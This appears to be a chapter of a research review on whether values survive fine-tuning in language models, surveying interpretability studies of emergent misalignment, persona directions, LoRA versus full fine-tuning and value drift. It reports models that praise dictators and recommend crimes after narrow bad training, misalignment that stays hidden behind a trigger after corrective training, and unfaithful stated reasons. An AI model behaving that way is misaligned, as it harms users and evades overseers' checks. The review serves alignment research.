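Researchers who compare a fine-tuned network with its original usually test only part of the criterion. None of the comparisons described here fits a causal model of a value to a network by interchange, updates the network and then checks the model again. Some use methods close to the full test but apply them to an ability, such as addition, while others study traits that resemble values but use looser methods.

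Such comparisons can show that a place, a representation or a value has survived. A place survives if the same attention heads or directions in activation space still matter. A representation survives if the activations still carry the same information and later layers still respond to it in the same way. For a value to survive, what is represented must also keep its weight in the network's choices. One can survive without another, as in the indifferent agent, which still represented financial harm but gave it no weight.

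### Keeping track of objects in boxes

Prakash and colleagues made one of the most complete comparisons, though they studied an ability rather than values. They told the language model Llama-7B which object was in each of seven boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. They then searched for the attention heads responsible, which are the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another. When they replaced the output of all but 72 heads with its average, Llama answered as accurately as before.

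They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama and replaced the output of every other head with its average. Vicuna had been fine-tuned on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic.

| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with Llama's 72 heads only | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 89% |
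| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of heads averaged 1% or less. Goat and FLoat needed more heads to reach their full accuracy, and a new search in each model found a set of 175 heads that included most of the original ones.

These scores show that the heads are sufficient but don't show what they do, so the researchers also used interchange. For example, the base input might be a question about the first box on its list, and the source input a question about the third box on a list with different boxes and objects. If a head carries the position of the right object, copying its output from the source should make the network name the third object in the base. The heads that had this effect in Llama produced it about as well or better in the fine-tuned models.

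Finally, the researchers copied activations from Goat and FLoat into Llama. Copying the outputs of the attention heads that fetch the object's name made Llama as accurate as the fine-tuned models. This could have failed if fine-tuning had rotated or rescaled the activations.

The interchange results support the reading in which the old alignment stays frozen, at the level of whole heads. The copying between models is evidence about whether versions can exchange activations. Together they show that the representation stayed in its old place while the update added heads that performed the same function. But the researchers copied activations only from the new models to the old one, and always from a run on the same input. This tests whether the signals are compatible, not whether the old causal model predicts the effect of a different signal. They also studied only one task, so other abilities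 may not be as stable.

### A search that did not find the variable

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had less success with addition, where the variable was the carry. Dalton compared checkpoints, or saved versions, of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers published each stage of its later training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

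Probes read the carry from the activations about equally well after the first stage and after the last. Dalton then fitted Boundless DAS to both checkpoints. In every test pair, one sum had a carry into a chosen column and the other did not, and swapping the carry should have changed exactly one digit of the answer. On 64 new pairs, the swap gave the predicted answer once in the earlier checkpoint (1.6%) and eight times in the final one (12.5%). Copying whole activations at eight positions in one layer never produced the predicted answer.

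These scores don't show that the carry has no causal role in either checkpoint. According to Dalton, the computation may be spread over many places, the carry may be encoded non-linearly, the search may have covered the wrong layers or failed to find the best rotation, or the model may not add in the way the causal model specifies. The scores also don't show that the carry's role grew during training, since one search may have gone better than the other. Allowing a richer alignment map isn't an obvious remedy, because Sutter and colleagues used one to obtain successful swaps of a carry that was probably a parasite feature.

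The difficulty for a persistence test comes before the update, because a causal model has to fit the original network before anyone can test whether it still fits. Probes alone would have suggested that the carry survived training intact, but they show only that the information survived.

Dalton did find a difference in the checkpoints' written reasoning. The models work through a sum in words before answering if asked to, so Dalton gave each checkpoint reasoning written by another and asked for the answer. Accuracy depended on which checkpoint had written the reasoning and hardly on which one read it. Reasoning from the final checkpoint helped all three the most. Part of the causal path from question to answer therefore ran through the written reasoning.

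The same could be true of a value. If a chatbot writes that a request might hurt someone and then refuses, an evaluator can swap that sentence between versions without an alignment map. A search limited to the activations produced by the request would miss this step. The evaluator would still have to check that the sentence affects the decision, because models don't always report their reasons faithfully. Dalton ran this check for addition by blocking the model's access to individual steps of its reasoning. Steps that used a carry affected later predictions more after preference optimisation and after reinforcement learning than after the first stage, but only the final checkpoint's written reasoning clearly improved its answers.

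### Bad advice with broad effects

The evidence that bears most directly on values comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples from one narrow area makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

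Researchers usually measure the effect by asking open questions and having another language model judge the answers. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores low on alignment. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48, so percentages from different studies aren't comparable.

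Fine-tuning of this kind damages a value, but some of the original arrangement may remain. In terms of the toy agent, harm may have lost all its weight, with w falling to 0. Or the network may still have both a careful and a reckless persona, and the update may have changed which one is the default. In the second case, most of the old causal model would still be true.

### A persona that the original already had

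Nadaf looked for such a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, before any fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each field of advice, the four main directions of this difference form what Nadaf calls a persona subspace, within an activation space of 5,120 dimensions. The subspaces from four unrelated fields overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

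Nadaf then held the subspace fixed and intervened on it in two ways, by removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data and by adding it to the original model.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad data | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| Original, with the persona subspace added at increasing strength | 0.0% to 45.4% |

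Adding a random vector of the same size to the original model had no such effect. So the original model's later layers could already turn a reckless persona signal into misaligned answers. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on the bad data built on an existing representation.

The evidence that the representation explains the fine-tuned model's conduct is weaker. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was generating answers, misalignment fell by about a third. The remaining misalignment may not depend on the subspace, or the removal may have been a weak intervention. If the update had changed only the default persona, restoring the careful persona should restore most of the old conduct. But removing a signal sets it to zero, which may not be the value the network computes for a careful speaker. A closer test would run the original model with a cautious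 prompt, copy its persona activations into the fine-tuned model, and check whether harm again affected the model's answers as much as it did before fine-tuning.

The removal during training also had a serious side effect. The model no longer learned the narrow behaviour in the bad data, and a measure of that behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf cannot tell whether the intervention blocked misalignment in particular or any capacity to represent a bad character. All of these results come from one model, and they lack the high-level side of an interchange test, which is a causal model that predicts each answer.

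Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related results in four models from three families. They used existing sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people can try to describe. For each model, they compared a version fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. The version trained on harmful advice had stronger features for jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and role play, and weaker ones for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

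Strengthening a single feature could misalign models that had received good advice. One feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Weakening a feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 model brought its rate of misaligned answers close to 1%. Randomly chosen features induced almost no misalignment. But the amount a feature had shifted during fine-tuning didn't predict how strongly it controlled misalignment. An evaluator who looked only for the largest internal changes after an update could easily pick features that have little effect on misalignment.

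Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards. This is a correlation across questions, so it does not show which parts of the original network were responsible.

### Shared attention heads

If fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice leads to similar misconduct, it may work through the same parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this with three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they estimated the direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the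 original and measured how far the original's activations moved in that direction.

Of 368 candidate heads, three appeared in the top five for all three versions. If the lists had been drawn at random, about 0.001 heads would be expected to appear in all of them. To test whether the heads affected behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those from the original model while the fine-tuned model generated answers.

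| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the original's outputs in the top five heads | With the original's outputs in random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The overlap shows that different updates of one model act through the same heads. It doesn't show what those heads did in the original, so it doesn't yet establish that a representation persists, let alone a value. The replacement is more informative because it resembles the reading of the test that puts old activations into the new network. The new network partly passes, since its later layers still respond to the original's signals with better answers. But the original's outputs came from the same text each time, so the experiment didn't check how the fine-tuned model would respond to a signal from a different request.

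Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models. On average, this recovered between 59% and 119% of those heads' own effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore seem to do similar things in all three versions. The evidence is limited, though, because these last experiments used only nine questions, and the fixed answers they compared all came from the medical model.

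### Same data, different training method

Whether an update changes a value depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the training data. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the flawed code. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, which takes less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose rank limits how many independent directions the change can use. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which is close to the background rate.

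Lower-rank LoRA updates produced more misalignment, with rates of 10.4% at rank 1 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn flawed code as a separate skill, so it draws on a bad persona the model already has. Consistent with this, LoRA moved the activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it. But full fine-tuning still produced misalignment in about 22% of answers when the model was trained on bad medical advice.

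The same experiments show that a simple measure of internal change can mislead. Drake and Eberstadt also measured movement along the line from the instruction-tuned model back to its base model, the version before instruction training. All four fine-tuned versions of the instruction-tuned model had moved towards the base by a similar amount, regardless of the training method or whether the training code was flawed or secure. Only the version that combined LoRA with flawed code showed much misalignment, so a monitor that treated movement towards the base as a loss of values would have raised three false alarms.

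It is also unclear how similar different bad personas are. Nadaf found that three fine-tunes shifted activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random updates. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers, and corrected for activations varying much more in some directions than in others. The directions for financial and sports advice had a similarity of 0.57 before the correction and 0.04 after. The studies used different models and measured different things, so both may be right. But anyone who claims that an update left a representation "in the same direction" has to say how they measured it.

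The difference matters for a frozen alignment. When Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction from a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, misalignment fell from 21% to 10% if the direction came from that model. Removing the direction found in a model fine-tuned on flawed code didn't remove the behaviour. An evaluator who located misalignment in one fine-tuned model and looked for it in the same place in another could have concluded that the second was fine.

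In a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, they also tried to prevent misalignment by steering the model away from the persona direction during training. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%, and the result held in three repetitions. They think training pushed harder towards the persona to offset the steering. Nadaf's removal of a persona subspace had the opposite effect, but removing a signal is a different intervention from pushing it negative. An alignment map that works for testing a network may therefore work poorly for controlling how the network changes.

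### Updates that teach a false fact

An update that seems to concern only beliefs can also affect values. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to give false answers with no harmful content. When the false answers were wrong solutions to maths problems, misalignment on unrelated questions rose from 4% for mild errors to over 60% for the most absurd ones.

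They then trained 12 models, each on a different false fact, as a developer might when updating a model's knowledge. Every model asserted its false fact afterwards, but a truthfulness probe showed that some still represented the true version as more credible. Those models were also the most misaligned (the correlation was 0.96, excluding one outlier). When the training data described a coherent world in which the false fact was true, instead of telling the model to assert it, the model usually believed the fact more, and it was less misaligned in 11 of the 12 cases.

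In these models, a persisting representation of the truth was associated with worse behavior in general. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think that the conflict between what a model asserts and what it represents causes the misalignment, though a correlation across 12 facts can't establish this. Either way, an evaluator still needs to test harm avoidance even when an update was only meant to correct a fact. Filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset.

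### Misalignment behind a trigger

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report that Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that trying to undo emergent misalignment with further training on harmless data can hide the problem without removing it. The models gave acceptable answers to general questions but remained misaligned when a prompt resembled the original training context. Mixing harmless examples into the bad data had a similar effect, as did including a prompt during training that asked for the bad behaviour.

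Behavioural evidence shows that a bad disposition persisted here. This comes closer to showing a persisting value than the discovery of a shared direction does, because the disposition still determined what the models did in the right context. It doesn't show where the disposition was stored or whether the same mechanism produced it before and after the harmless training. The causal model of the misaligned network might still be correct for prompts like the original ones but wrong for the rest.

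Nadaf's attempt to remove the persona adds some internal evidence. Nadaf edited the model's weights in a way meant to stop the network from writing to the persona subspace, then added the persona signal back at increasing strength and measured the strength at which misaligned answers became more probable relative to aligned ones. That strength was the same for the edited and unedited models. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay in the space that the edit should have cleared.

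The frozen location still had its old effect, and refitting led back to almost the same location, which shows that a representation survived an update designed to remove it. A prompt similar to those that bring back hidden misalignment also made misaligned answers more probable in the edited model. But Nadaf tried that prompt at only one strength and measured the probabilities of prepared answers, so the experiment didn't show how the edited model would behave in conversation.

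### Stances during training

Behavioural studies can follow many more updates because they need no alignment map. *Value Drifts* tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through later training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. The study defined the model's value on a topic as its average mix of these stances.

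Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances early and strongly, and two datasets that developers commonly use gave the same original model different stances. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training. When it was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

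Preference optimisation with a standard dataset changed the models' stances less. *Value Drifts* describes the changes as minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The paper's explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually express nearly the same stance, so a model can learn little from the contrast. Preference optimisation did reshape stances when the dataset was built to have a clear contrast, and the results varied by algorithm.

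These measurements apply to the behavioural criterion and don't show whether a causal model still fits, on any reading of that question. A stance also differs from a value in the sense used here. *Value Drifts* suggests that the shift towards neutrality probably occurred because WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. The Llama model may have learned to talk cautiously about immigration while giving the same weight as before to the people affected. To find out, someone would have to run swaps on the same checkpoints, for example by copying an appraisal of who would suffer from a policy into a question about a harmless one.
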